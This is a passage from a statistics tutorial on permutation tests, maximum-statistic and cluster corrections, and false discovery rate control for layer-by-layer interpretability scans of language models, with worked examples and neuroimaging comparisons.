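How the scores are shuffled can determine whether a result is significant. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) correlates several interpretability metrics with the transfer scores of 21 models. For one metric, ANC, the correlation is 0.84. Shuffling the scores freely among all 21 models gave a p-value of 0.0001, but shuffling them only within model families gave 0.405. For another metric, ILO, the correlation is 0.90, and the p-value rose from 0.0001 to 0.014. ANC's correlation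 may come mostly from differences between families, which many other family properties could explain equally well. But the within-family test also has less power, because it ignores all differences between families and only four families had two or more members to shuffle. A p-value of 0.405 therefore leaves open whether ANC predicts transfer within a family.

### Shuffling attention heads within layers

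Pandey tested whether a model uses the same attention heads when it agrees with a user's false belief as when it handles false statements in general. The two tasks used different questions. For each task, Pandey ranked the model's heads by how much their output changed between true and false versions of the prompts, then counted how many heads appeared near the top of both rankings. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same. Two random sets of 15 would share about one.

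Random sets of heads are too weak a baseline if the important heads for most tasks sit in the same few layers. Gemma-2-2B has eight heads per layer. If the top 15 heads for both tasks lay in the same three layers, two random choices of 15 from those 24 heads would already share nine or ten. Pandey therefore shuffled the head labels 10,000 times within each layer, which keeps the number of important heads per layer fixed. No shuffle matched the real overlap in any of the eight models tested this way. Pandey did not run this test on five other models, including Phi-4, which had the smallest overlap.

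*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* gives another reason to shuffle within layers. Heads in one layer receive the same inputs, so a test that counts every head as a separate observation overstates the evidence.

Both tests assume that heads in the same layer are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. This is doubtful, because some heads may produce larger outputs than their neighbours whatever the task. Pandey's control comparisons suggest as much, since even unrelated tasks, about sentiment and topic, shared four to seven times as many top heads as expected by chance. The layer-stratified shuffle therefore rules out only the explanation that both tasks depend on the same layers. The better evidence for something specific to truth and falsehood is that tasks involving correctness shared 12 to 25 times as many heads as expected by chance. The test also treats the prompts and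 the model as fixed, so its tiny p-value does not extend to new prompts or models.

### The smallest p-value that a shuffle can give

Suppose the researcher makes B random shuffles, and b of them give a statistic at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, derive this from ranks. If the null hypothesis is true, the real statistic is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks among the shuffled statistics, so the chance that b or fewer shuffles reach it is (b + 1)/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains the extra 1 by noting that the unshuffled data are one of the possible arrangements, so the researcher has to count them among the shuffles.

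Many programs have reported b/B instead. This is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that infinitely many shuffles would give, but a test based on it rejects too often. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 5%, the true error rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is only 5.1%, but the problem becomes serious when the researcher runs many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have b = 0 by chance, and their p-values of zero will remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons.

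In the invented scan, using 1,000 shuffles and the formula b/B would produce at least one p-value of zero in 47% of empty scans if the cells were independent. With the correct formula, 1,000 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/1,001, so no cell could pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/640. Reaching that threshold would take at least 12,799 shuffles.

More shuffles don't help when there are too few units. With n pairs there are only 2ⁿ patterns of signs, including the real one. One published layer sweep used 12 pairs, which gives 4,096 patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/4096. In a two-sided test it doubles to 1/2048, because reversing every sign gives an equally extreme result in the other direction.

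| Independent pairs | Sign patterns | Smallest p, one-sided | Smallest p, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.00049 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.00003 | 0.00006 |

With twelve pairs, even the strongest effect could not pass Bonferroni's threshold for 640 cells. An experiment that treats its three templates as the independent units could not reach p = 0.05 even at a single cell chosen in advance.

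In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched the 384 attention heads of Pythia-410M for small sets that control how the model responds to the counts of two symbols in a prompt. They test a target only if the data for choosing the heads and the data for evaluating them each contain at least eight unique pair clusters, where a cluster is a matched pair of prompts and all its repetitions. Otherwise, they record the target as "not testable" and give no p-value. Eight is a convention, since six pairs are enough for a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

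The rule excluded three of their four main conditions. In those three, the order of the symbols follows a fixed pattern, so all 96 evaluation rows for a given count are the same prompt, and the model gives the same output each time apart from rounding. An ordinary standard error would be close to zero, and even a trivial difference would give a very large t statistic.

The remaining condition puts the symbols in random order, so its pairs do differ. In each of 99 trials, Li and colleagues swapped the two labels within randomly chosen clusters, applying the same swap to every repetition in a cluster. They then reran the entire search for heads, so that the comparison accounts for the search. No trial matched the real result, so p = (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 trials. They also calculate that the true chance of a shuffled search doing as well as the real one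 could be as high as 3.7%.

### When sign flips failed on brain images

In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) tested the sign-flip method on fMRI data from 499 subjects in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu. The subjects had only rested in the scanner, so the data contained no real task effect. The researchers invented task timings, analysed the data as if the subjects had followed them, and drew 1,000 random groups of subjects for each setting. A correct method should find a false effect in 5% of the groups.

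Permutation tests that compared two groups of subjects came close to 5%. Sign-flip tests of a single group's average did not always do so, and they performed worst on the Oulu data. Eklund and colleagues first suspected skewed data and outliers. They tried a transformation that reduces skew, a regression that gives outliers less weight, two-sided tests, more thorough corrections for head movement, the bootstrap instead of sign flips, and an adjustment for the whole brain's average signal. Some of these worked in some settings, but none worked in all.

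Maps of the false positives then suggested another cause. Many were near large veins, especially the one along the top of the brain. The signal there happened to follow the invented timings in many subjects at once. Flipping signs cannot remove an artefact that shifts most subjects in the same direction, because the test detects consistent shifts. When the researchers compared two groups, the artefact was present in both and cancelled out.

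They solved the problem by cleaning the data with ICA FIX, a program that splits each subject's scan into components and removes those that a trained classifier labels as noise. The false-positive rate for the Beijing data was close to 5% even without cleaning. The Cambridge data needed both the cleaning and a two-sided test. For the Oulu data, the researchers also had to retrain the classifier on hand-labelled components from ten Oulu subjects. A two-sided sign-flip test helps because it combines both tails, so too many results in one tail can partly offset too few in the other. But it doesn't always help, and it increased the false positives of a conventional method that doesn't use shuffling.

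### What skewed patching effects would do

Activation patching is more vulnerable to this problem than a comparison of probe scores. Almost any replacement disturbs the model a little, so patched and unpatched runs are not interchangeable. The researcher therefore has to use the weaker null hypothesis, that the average change in the output is zero, and assume that the changes are distributed symmetrically. That assumption can easily fail if a patch has little effect on most prompts and a large effect on a few.

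Suppose a patch lowers the score of the correct answer by 1 in 90% of prompt pairs and raises it by 9 in the other 10%, so its average effect is zero. A sample of twelve pairs has a 28% chance of containing none of the large increases. All twelve differences are then −1, the two-sided p-value is 2/4096, and the researcher would conclude that the patch lowers the score on average. With 40 pairs, the false-positive rate of a two-sided test at the 5% level falls, but only to just under 10%.

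Skew can also hide a real effect. If a patch raises the score in three of the 40 pairs and changes nothing in the other 37, only the three nonzero differences affect the sign-flip test, because flipping the sign of a zero does nothing. The one-sided p-value is then 1/8, however large those differences are. Caution is warranted when an average depends on three pairs, but a researcher who reads only the p-value would miss them. Plotting the 40 differences at the leading cells reveals both problems.

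A better design is to patch in both directions, as Li and colleagues do when they score their sets of heads. In the invented scan, the researcher would put the honest activation into the deceptive run and measure how far the output moves towards the honest answer, then put the deceptive activation into the honest run and measure how far the output moves away from the honest answer. The researcher would then average the two numbers for each pair. Swapping the labels of the two prompts exactly reverses the sign of this average, so its distribution is symmetric about zero whenever the prompts are interchangeable, even if the separate effects are skewed. If patching lowers the score by the same amount in both directions merely because it disturbs the model, the two changes cancel, much as the vein artefact did when Eklund and colleagues compared two groups.

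## Correcting every cell with the maximum statistic, and the alternatives

Shuffling in a way that is consistent with the null hypothesis gives a valid p-value at one cell. To correct for all 640 cells of the invented scan, the researcher applies each shuffle to the whole map and keeps only the map's largest value, the maximum statistic. The distribution of this statistic over many shuffles gives a single threshold that applies to every cell.

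### The algorithm

If a scan contains no real effects, it produces a false positive exactly when its largest value passes the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* points out. So the researcher only needs to know how large the largest value gets by chance. Westfall and Young showed in 1993 how to find this out by resampling, and Nichols and Holmes (2002), in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*, explained the approach to brain imaging researchers. In the invented scan it works like this:

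1. Calculate the t statistic at each of the 640 cells from the real differences.
2. Draw a random sign for each of the 40 prompt pairs, and multiply that pair's differences at all 640 cells by it.
3. Recalculate the 640 t statistics, write down the largest absolute value, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 9,999 such maxima, then add the maximum of the real map to make 10,000.
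5. For each cell, count how many of the 10,000 maxima are at least as large as its real t statistic, ignoring the sign. That share is the cell's corrected p-value.

The same list also gives a threshold. Under the rule in *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling*, the threshold for a 5% familywise error rate is the 501st largest of 10,000 maxima, and every cell above it is significant.

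These p-values need no further correction, which saves a lot of computing. Reaching Bonferroni's threshold for 640 cells took at least 12,799 shuffles, whereas 999 shuffles are enough here to give a corrected p-value as low as 0.001.

### Five pairs and three layers

Suppose the researcher has only five pairs and tests three layers at the last token, so that the whole calculation fits on a page. Each entry is a pair's difference in probe score, deceptive minus honest, in hundredths.

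| Layer | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.06 |
| 11 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 10.16 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.50 |

A two-sided test on five pairs can't reach 0.05, so suppose the researcher predicted in advance that deceptive prompts would score higher, and keeps the largest t instead of the largest absolute t. With only 32 sign patterns, the researcher can try them all. Each row below covers two patterns. The last column gives the largest t for the second pattern, which flips only the pairs that the first leaves unflipped and so reverses the signs of all three t statistics in the row.

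| Pairs flipped | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Largest t | Largest t, other pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.06 | 10.16 | 3.50 | 10.16 | −2.06 |
| 2 | 4.81 | 1.81 | 2.23 | 4.81 | −1.81 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.05 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.81 | 2.23 | 2.23 | −1.20 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.38 | −0.65 |
| 2, 3 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.65 | −0.31 |
| 2, 4 | 2.06 | 0.78 | 1.58 | 2.06 | −0.78 |
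| 2, 5 | 1.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.20 | −0.53 |
| 3, 4 | −0.21 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 3, 5 | −0.65 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 4, 5 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.21 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.21 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 5 | −0.21 | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.53 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 3, 4, 5 | −1.20 | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1.20 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | −0.65 | −1.38 | −0.51 | −0.51 | 1.38 |

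Only the real data give a maximum of 10.16, so layer 11 has a corrected p-value of 1/32, or 0.031. Two of the 32 maxima reach layer 12's value of 3.50, so its corrected p-value is 2/32, or 0.063. Tested alone, layer 12 would also have a p-value of 1/32, because no other pattern gives that layer a t of 3.50. It is no longer significant after correction because flipping pair 2 turns layer 10's only negative difference positive and raises that layer's t to 4.81. The correction also raises layer 10's p-value from 3/32 to 4/32.

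Bonferroni would multiply the uncorrected p-values by three. Layers 11 and 12 would both end up at 3/32, or 0.094, and neither would pass. The maximum statistic can tell them apart because it compares the sizes of the t statistics, while their separate permutation p-values are equal. (Ordinary t-tests would let both layers through Bonferroni, but they assume that the differences follow a normal distribution, and nobody can check that with five pairs.)

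### What flipping all the cells together achieves

Giving all of a pair's cells the same sign preserves the correlation between cells. Flipping each cell separately would make the shuffled layers independent, so their maximum would tend to be larger and the threshold would be stricter than it needs to be.

Groppe, Urbach and Kutas (2011), in *Mass univariate analysis of event-related brain potentials/fields I*, describe the two extremes for a pair of scalp electrodes. To keep the familywise rate at 5%, each test has to run at about 2.5% if the electrodes are independent, but can run at 5% if they are identical. The maximum statistic gives the right per-test level without an estimate of the effective number of tests.

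How much the maximum statistic improves on Bonferroni's correction depends on how correlated the cells are. If the 640 cells are independent, both methods set the threshold for t at about 4.4 and have a 14% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation at a given cell. If the layers at each position form four blocks of eight identical results, the scan has only 80 distinct results. The maximum statistic's threshold then drops to about 3.7 and its chance of detection rises to 31%, while Bonferroni's stays at 14%.

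Real recordings tend to fall in between. Groppe and colleagues compared brain responses to rare and common words with 5,226 tests over 26 electrodes and 800 milliseconds. With the maximum statistic, the significance level for each test was about 0.005%, five times Bonferroni's level but still a thousandth of the usual 5%. They advise leaving out measurements where an effect is unlikely. In a language model, no effect is possible before the first token at which two prompts differ, because their activations are identical there at every layer. Including those cells only increases Bonferroni's divisor.

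### Why control is strong

So far we have assumed that no cell has an effect. To claim that particular cells do, a researcher needs strong control, which keeps the chance of any false positive among the cells without an effect at or below 5%, whatever effects the other cells have. Weak control guarantees this only when no cell has an effect. Cluster statistics, which test runs of neighbouring cells, provide only weak control for single cells.

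The maximum statistic has strong control because, in every shuffle, the maximum over the whole map is at least as large as the maximum over the cells with no effect. If the researcher knew which cells had no effect, a threshold computed from those cells alone would hold the error rate at 5%. The threshold from the whole map is at least as high, so it also keeps the error rate at or below 5%.

The argument requires the shuffle to be valid for the cells with no effect, taken together. Suppose the scan uses honest, deceptive and playful prompts, and the researcher shuffles all three labels to test honest against deceptive. At some cell, honest and deceptive scores may have the same distribution while playful scores vary far more. Shuffling mixes the playful scores into the other groups, so the shuffled data no longer resemble data generated under the null hypothesis. Shuffling only the two labels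 being compared avoids this.

### Putting the cells on one scale

A single threshold makes sense only if a value of 4 is about as surprising at one cell as at another. Winkler and colleagues therefore require a statistic with the same null distribution everywhere in the image. The t statistic, unlike a raw average difference, comes close because it divides each average by its standard error.

Suppose the probe scores are three times as noisy in the upper 16 layers as in the lower 16, and the researcher takes the maximum of the raw averages. Nearly every maximum will then come from the upper layers. The familywise error rate is still correct, but a cell in the lower layers needs an average difference of about 11 standard errors to pass, instead of about 4.4, so the scan will miss all but very large effects there.

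Dividing by the standard error doesn't always make cells comparable, because the t statistics for a skewed patching effect and a well-behaved probe score can have quite different tails. Westfall and Young's alternative, which *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* describes alongside the maximum statistic, is to convert every cell's result to a p-value first and keep the smallest p-value in each shuffle. This makes cells comparable even when they use different measures. But if the p-values also come from shuffling, many cells will tie at the smallest possible value unless the researcher runs a great many shuffles.

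### Repeating the search inside every shuffle

Taking the maximum across cells after each shuffle of the labels repeats the search for the best cell. Researchers often search over other things too. They may tune the probe, compare two kinds of classifier, or choose which tokens to average. If they used the labels in any of these steps, they have to redo that step with each set of shuffled labels.

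Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured the error that comes from leaving the selection step out of a permutation test. The simulations imitate a health study in which 40 people wear sensors and each contributes many recordings, all unrelated to the diagnosis. The analysis picks one of several classification pipelines and reports its AUROC. One version of the permutation test shuffles the diagnoses after the choice and refits only the chosen pipeline, while the other repeats the choice in every shuffle.

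| Candidate pipelines | False positives, shuffled after the choice | False positives, choice repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 4.0% |

Each row rests on only 25 to 30 simulated studies, so the 24% is six studies and the 4% is one. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its cause is clear enough. With eight candidates, choosing the best one again after each shuffle raised the 95th percentile of the shuffled AUROCs from 0.667 to 0.719. A study that shuffles labels only for the original winner compares its result with the lower figure. A scan has far more than eight candidates. If a researcher picked the best of 640 independent cells and then shuffled labels at that cell alone, a scan with no real signal would give p < 0.05 almost every time.

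The rank argument behind permutation p-values also explains why the full procedure works. If the researcher applies the whole analysis, from the labelled data to the reported number, to every labelling, the real result still has a random rank under the null hypothesis. The analysis can include any amount of searching, provided the search is the same for every labelling. Alve adds that this covers only an analysis the researcher has fixed, and can't correct for choices made earlier while looking at previous results.

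In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) appends a right or wrong answer to each of 300 questions and follows the model's activations through its layers. Marín corrects the comparisons between groups across each model's layers. A separate analysis measures how strongly each layer favours the right answer over the wrong one, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. For this analysis, Marín selects the layer with the lowest average and runs an ordinary t-test on it, without correcting for having selected it that way.

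The gap is harmless here because no correction for a few dozen layers would change the result for either Llama-2 13B or the model with the weakest effect. The lowest average in Llama-2 13B is 0.08. Scores between 0 and 1 with that average can't vary much, so with 300 questions the t-statistic must be at least 25 in absolute value. In the model with the weakest effect, the lowest average is 0.32 and the t-statistic is at least 6 in absolute value.

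Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, makes it quick to refit hundreds of probes in every shuffle. Braun (2026) uses it in *Excess Separability*, a study of whether a model's activations reveal that it saw a benchmark's questions during training (contamination). The regression's predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels, and the matrix depends only on the activations. Once the matrix is calculated for a layer, refitting the probe to shuffled labels takes a single multiplication, so a thousand shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. Refitting also makes the test more accurate. In simulations without contamination, resampling the questions while holding the probe fixed gave up to 8.7% false positives, and refitting it in every shuffle gave about 2%.

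Braun's own shuffles treated the method's baseline as exact. The method subtracts this baseline to allow for ordinary differences in wording, but estimates it from a random split of the reference questions. In four tests on real models, the estimate varied more than the shuffled results did. Allowing for that variation raised the paper's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

### The best of many layer pairs

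Researchers who compare two models often calculate the similarity of every layer in one to every layer in the other, then report the best match. This search is larger than a scan of one model, since two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs. Gröger and colleagues calculated how much it can inflate the result when the models have nothing in common. If chance similarities have mean μ and a spread of at most σ, the expected maximum over M pairs satisfies

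E[maximum] ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant. The derivation assumes that the chance of a single pair exceeding μ by t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The chance that any of the M pairs does so is then at most M times as large, whether or not the pairs are independent. This bound becomes small only once t is well above σ√(2 log M), which is where the square root comes from.

The bound grows slowly with the number of pairs, M. Going from two 32-layer models to two 80-layer models multiplies M by more than six, but √(log M) rises only from 2.63 to 2.96, or 12%. Correlation between layers can keep the actual inflation below the bound.

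Their correction, the input shuffling described earlier, also uses the maximum statistic, with the same shuffle for every layer. If τ is the 5% threshold from the shuffled maxima and T is the real maximum, they report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ. A best match of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17. They also tried correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the best corrected score, but in simulated models with unrelated layers, that score still rose with the number of layers.

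Gröger and colleagues then returned to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that as models improve, their internal representations converge, even between image models and text models. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 matched images and texts. The table shows the correlation between the language model's ability and its best match with the vision model.

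| Similarity measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA, another neighbour measure | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

After the correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry, as measured by CKA and Procrustes distance, disappeared. Two other global measures also lost their trends, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. The search over layers probably explains the smaller part of this change. The correction also removes the inflation that comes from having more vector components than inputs (up to eight times as many here), and that inflation grows much faster than √(log M).

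### Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

The maximum statistic requires the raw differences and a valid shuffle, so a reader with only a table of p-values can't compute it. It may also be too strict for a researcher looking for leads. The other common methods require only p-values.

Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/640, the next with 0.05/639, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It controls the familywise error rate as Bonferroni does and never finds fewer cells. *Multiple comparison correction methods for whole-body magnetic resonance imaging* calls it a simple but powerful extension of Bonferroni. That is a fair description for five planned tests, where each success noticeably relaxes the next threshold. In a scan, eight successes only reduce the divisor from 640 to 632, which barely changes the threshold. Westfall and Young also have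 a stepwise version of the maximum statistic, which drops the cells already found and takes the maxima over the rest. In the example with five pairs, it would still not find layer 12, because the maximum of 4.81 comes from layer 10.

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure for controlling the false discovery rate also sorts the p-values. It finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is no more than (i/640) × 0.05, and treats that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. If 29 results pass, the cut-off is 29/640 × 0.05, or about 0.0023, which is 29 times Bonferroni's.

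The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular technical sense. Negative correlations can break it, and they may well occur in a model whose later layers cancel the output of earlier layers. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version holds under any dependence. It divides the cut-offs by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/640, which is about 7.

In the version of the invented scan with 60 real effects of half a standard deviation and 580 empty cells, all independent, the methods compare roughly as follows:

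| Method | Real cells found, of 60 | False cells | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 8 | 0.05 | "There is an effect at this cell", from p-values alone |
| Holm | 8 | 0.05 | The same, especially for a few planned cells |
| Maximum statistic | 8, more if cells correlate | 0.05 | The same, when a valid shuffle exists |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 28 | 1 | "Most of these cells are real", as a list to follow up |
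| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 9 or 10 | 0.1 | The same, when the dependence may be awkward |

Here, getting Benjamini and Yekutieli's guarantee means losing nearly all the power that controlling the false discovery rate was supposed to add. Groppe and colleagues report that the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controlled its error rate in realistic simulations of scalp recordings, despite negative correlations, and they generally prefer it. This may not carry over to the layers of a language model, but a researcher can test whether it does with simulated effects.

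Repeated results do little harm to Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure. If every result appears eight times, the ranks and the total number of tests all grow eightfold, so the cut-offs stay the same. But when the procedure wrongly declares one result significant, it also declares the other seven copies significant. The 5% is the average proportion of false discoveries over many scans, and the proportion in a single scan can be much higher. Groppe and colleagues cite simulations by Korn and others in which the average was held at 10%, but for some settings at least 29% of the discoveries were false in one analysis in ten.

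The guarantee also applies to the list of discoveries as a whole, so it doesn't cover a claim about a single cell, such as "layer 11 at the last token". In the table's scan, about 4% of the discoveries are false on average, but a cell that barely passes the cut-off has about a 15% chance of being false.

Adding tests can even make the procedure more lenient. Suppose the researcher adds 200 cells at the instruction tokens, where honest and deceptive prompts contain different words and every cell shows a huge difference. These 200 certain discoveries raise the p-value cut-off from about 0.002 to 0.015. Among the original 640 cells, about 44 real effects and 9 false ones now pass, so about one in six of these discoveries is false, even though the false discovery rate over all 840 cells is still below 5%. Groppe and colleagues saw the same thing in their recordings, where the threshold for t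 was 3.00 over the whole period but 4.04 in an early window that left out the largest effects. They advise testing expected effects separately and keeping them out of the search for unexpected ones.

Rahimi and colleagues combine the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a requirement that their models agree. They ask whether a word's position matters differently for content words, such as nouns, and function words, such as prepositions. At each layer they shuffle the two word types 1,000 times, then apply the correction across layers. They report a depth only if all four models pass there in the same direction. This filter is strict, but it is weaker than four independent replications because the models process the same texts, so a quirk in the wording could affect all four.

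Braun instead tests one weighted combination of all the layers, with the weights fixed in advance. Because this is a single test, it needs no correction across layers. This approach suits a researcher who can predict how an effect should change with depth and doesn't need to identify a specific layer.

### Which tests belong to the family

All these methods correct only for the tests they are given. A heat map in a paper may show 640 cells, but the researcher may have tried three ways of scoring the output and two ways of aligning the tokens, then published the map that looked best. That makes six maps and 3,840 tests.

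*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) shows how much such choices can matter. Seventy research teams received the same fMRI data from 108 people making decisions about gambles, and tested the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. The teams analysed the data as they normally would, and no two used the same pipeline. Each team corrected for the whole brain and reported yes or no for each hypothesis.

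For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the teams answered yes. For each of three others, only four teams (5.7%) did, and for the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% did. So at least four realistic pipelines supported each hypothesis. The four teams may have been right, since nobody knows the true answers. But someone who tried all 70 pipelines and published the most favourable result could have reported support for any of the nine hypotheses, each time with a correction for the whole brain.

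Different correction methods explain only part of the disagreement. When the organisers applied one threshold and one definition of each region to all the teams' maps, the results varied about as much as before. The maps were often similar before thresholding, and an analysis that pooled them found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* repeated the exercise with a method that measures blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp. At least 80% of its 38 analyses agreed on five of seven hypotheses about groups of people.

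For a scan of a language model, the family should include every analysis that could have supplied the headline result, including discarded metrics, prompts, layers and pipelines. The maximum statistic allows this with only a modest rise in the threshold. The researcher applies the same sign pattern to all six maps, puts them on a common scale, and keeps the largest value across them. The threshold hardly changes if the maps are nearly identical, and it would rise only from about 4.4 to 5.0 even if all 3,840 tests were independent. Discarded sets of prompts contain different pairs, so they get their own random signs, but their cells go into the same maximum.

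The researcher could also decide beforehand to combine the pipelines instead of choosing among them. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* studies such combinations using maps from 55 of the 70 teams, assuming that every pipeline is correct. In the invented scan, the researcher could average the six standardised differences for each prompt pair at each cell and run the maximum statistic on that one map of 640 cells. A mistake in one pipeline would then distort the average, as might have happened in the fMRI study, where several teams had specified their models wrongly.

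Some choices can't be included in any family of tests, because nobody wrote them down or because the researcher can't say what they would have done if the data had been different. The only way to deal with these choices is to settle on an analysis and then run it unchanged on new prompt pairs.

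## Testing runs of neighbouring cells with cluster thresholds

The maximum statistic detects an effect only if at least one cell has a very large value. Signals in a residual stream often extend over several layers, and a weak one might raise t to about 3 in six adjacent layers without reaching the corrected threshold in any of them. Brain imaging researchers have the same problem, so they often test clusters of neighbouring voxels instead of single voxels. Cluster tests are better at detecting weak, widespread effects. But they depend on knowing how large clusters get by chance, and for years the most widely used software underestimated that size.

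### From single cells to clusters

Suppose the t statistics at the last token of the invented scan look like this:

| Layer | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The researcher first chooses a cluster-defining threshold. An uncorrected p-value of 0.01 is common. With 40 pairs, this corresponds to a t-value above 2.71 or below −2.71. The researcher then joins neighbouring cells that pass in the same direction, so layers 10 to 15 form one cluster.

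Pernet, Latinus and colleagues (2015), in *Cluster-based computational methods for mass univariate analyses of event-related brain potentials/fields*, describe three ways to measure a cluster. Its height is its largest value (here 3.8), its extent is the number of cells in it (6), and its mass is the sum of its values (19.6). They recommend mass in most situations because it reflects both how strong and how widespread an effect is.

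To find out how large clusters get by chance, the researcher applies the maximum statistic to clusters instead of cells. After each set of sign flips, they recalculate the map, form clusters using the same threshold and joining rule, and record only the largest. The corrected p-values come from these maxima as before. This limits the chance of finding any false cluster in the whole scan, but a significant cluster doesn't show that every layer in it has an effect.

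*Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that two neighbouring voxels are less likely than one to pass a threshold by chance, which is why a cluster's size counts as evidence. How much less likely depends on the correlation between neighbours, so a run of six layers that would rarely occur by chance in one model could be common in another.

### The five pairs again

The earlier example with five pairs and three layers is small enough to show the whole test. The real t statistics at layers 10, 11 and 12 were 2.06, 10.16 and 3.50, and the researcher had predicted positive values. With a cluster-defining threshold of 2, all three layers form one cluster. Only three of the other 31 sign patterns put any layer above 2. With pair 2 flipped, layers 10 and 12 are above the threshold but layer 11 is below it, so the largest cluster is a single layer. No other pattern produces a cluster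 of three layers, so the p-value of the real cluster is 1/32, or 0.031.

Other thresholds give these results:

| Cluster-defining threshold | Cluster in the real data | p-value by extent | p-value by mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Layers 10 to 12 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| 3 | Layers 11 and 12 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| 4 | Layer 11 | 2/32 | 1/32 |
| 5 | Layer 11 | 1/32 | 1/32 |

At a threshold of 4, the real cluster shrinks to one layer. Flipping pair 2 also leaves one layer above 4, so the two clusters have the same extent and the result is no longer significant. They still differ in mass, because the real layer has a t of 10.16 and the shuffled one has a t of 4.81.

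The test is valid at any of these thresholds, but *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* points out that the choice can greatly affect the outcome. Lowering the threshold favours broad, weak effects over narrow, strong ones. The researcher should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the map. Anyone who tries several thresholds must try the same ones after every shuffle and record the most favourable result each time.

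### Which cells are neighbours

In a brain image, neighbours are adjacent voxels, but the definition of adjacency can be stricter or looser. *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease* joins voxels only if they share a face. *Reduction of Pavlovian Bias in Schizophrenia* counts all eight surrounding cells as neighbours on a grid of time and frequency, two axes as different from each other as layers and token positions.

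At least three rules could define which cells count as neighbours in the invented scan. Joining only adjacent layers at the same position gives 620 neighbouring pairs of cells. Adding adjacent positions in the same layer brings the total to 1,228, and adding diagonals brings it to 2,406. Looser rules produce larger clusters by chance, so the size threshold from the shuffles will be higher.

Joining neighbouring layers is easiest to justify, because each layer adds its output to the same running vector. Adjacent tokens have no such link, so it is safer to join only layers unless the researcher has aligned positions by role and expects an effect to cover several positions.

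Neighbours can be defined by connections instead of by adjacency on a grid. *The Incremental Cluster Threshold-Free Cluster Enhancement Algorithm for Functional Connectivity Analysis* tests links between brain regions and defines a cluster as a connected set of links that all pass the threshold. A researcher could join two token positions if one attends strongly to the other. The researcher should then average the attention weights over the honest and deceptive prompts together, so that swapping the labels doesn't change which cells are neighbours.

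### The random field shortcut

Thousands of shuffles once took a lot of computation for a brain image, and two of the main fMRI programs, SPM and FSL, instead use a formula from random field theory. The theory treats the map as samples from a smooth, continuous random surface (*The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data*, 2009). It then approximates the upper tail of the maximum statistic's null distribution (*Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis*).

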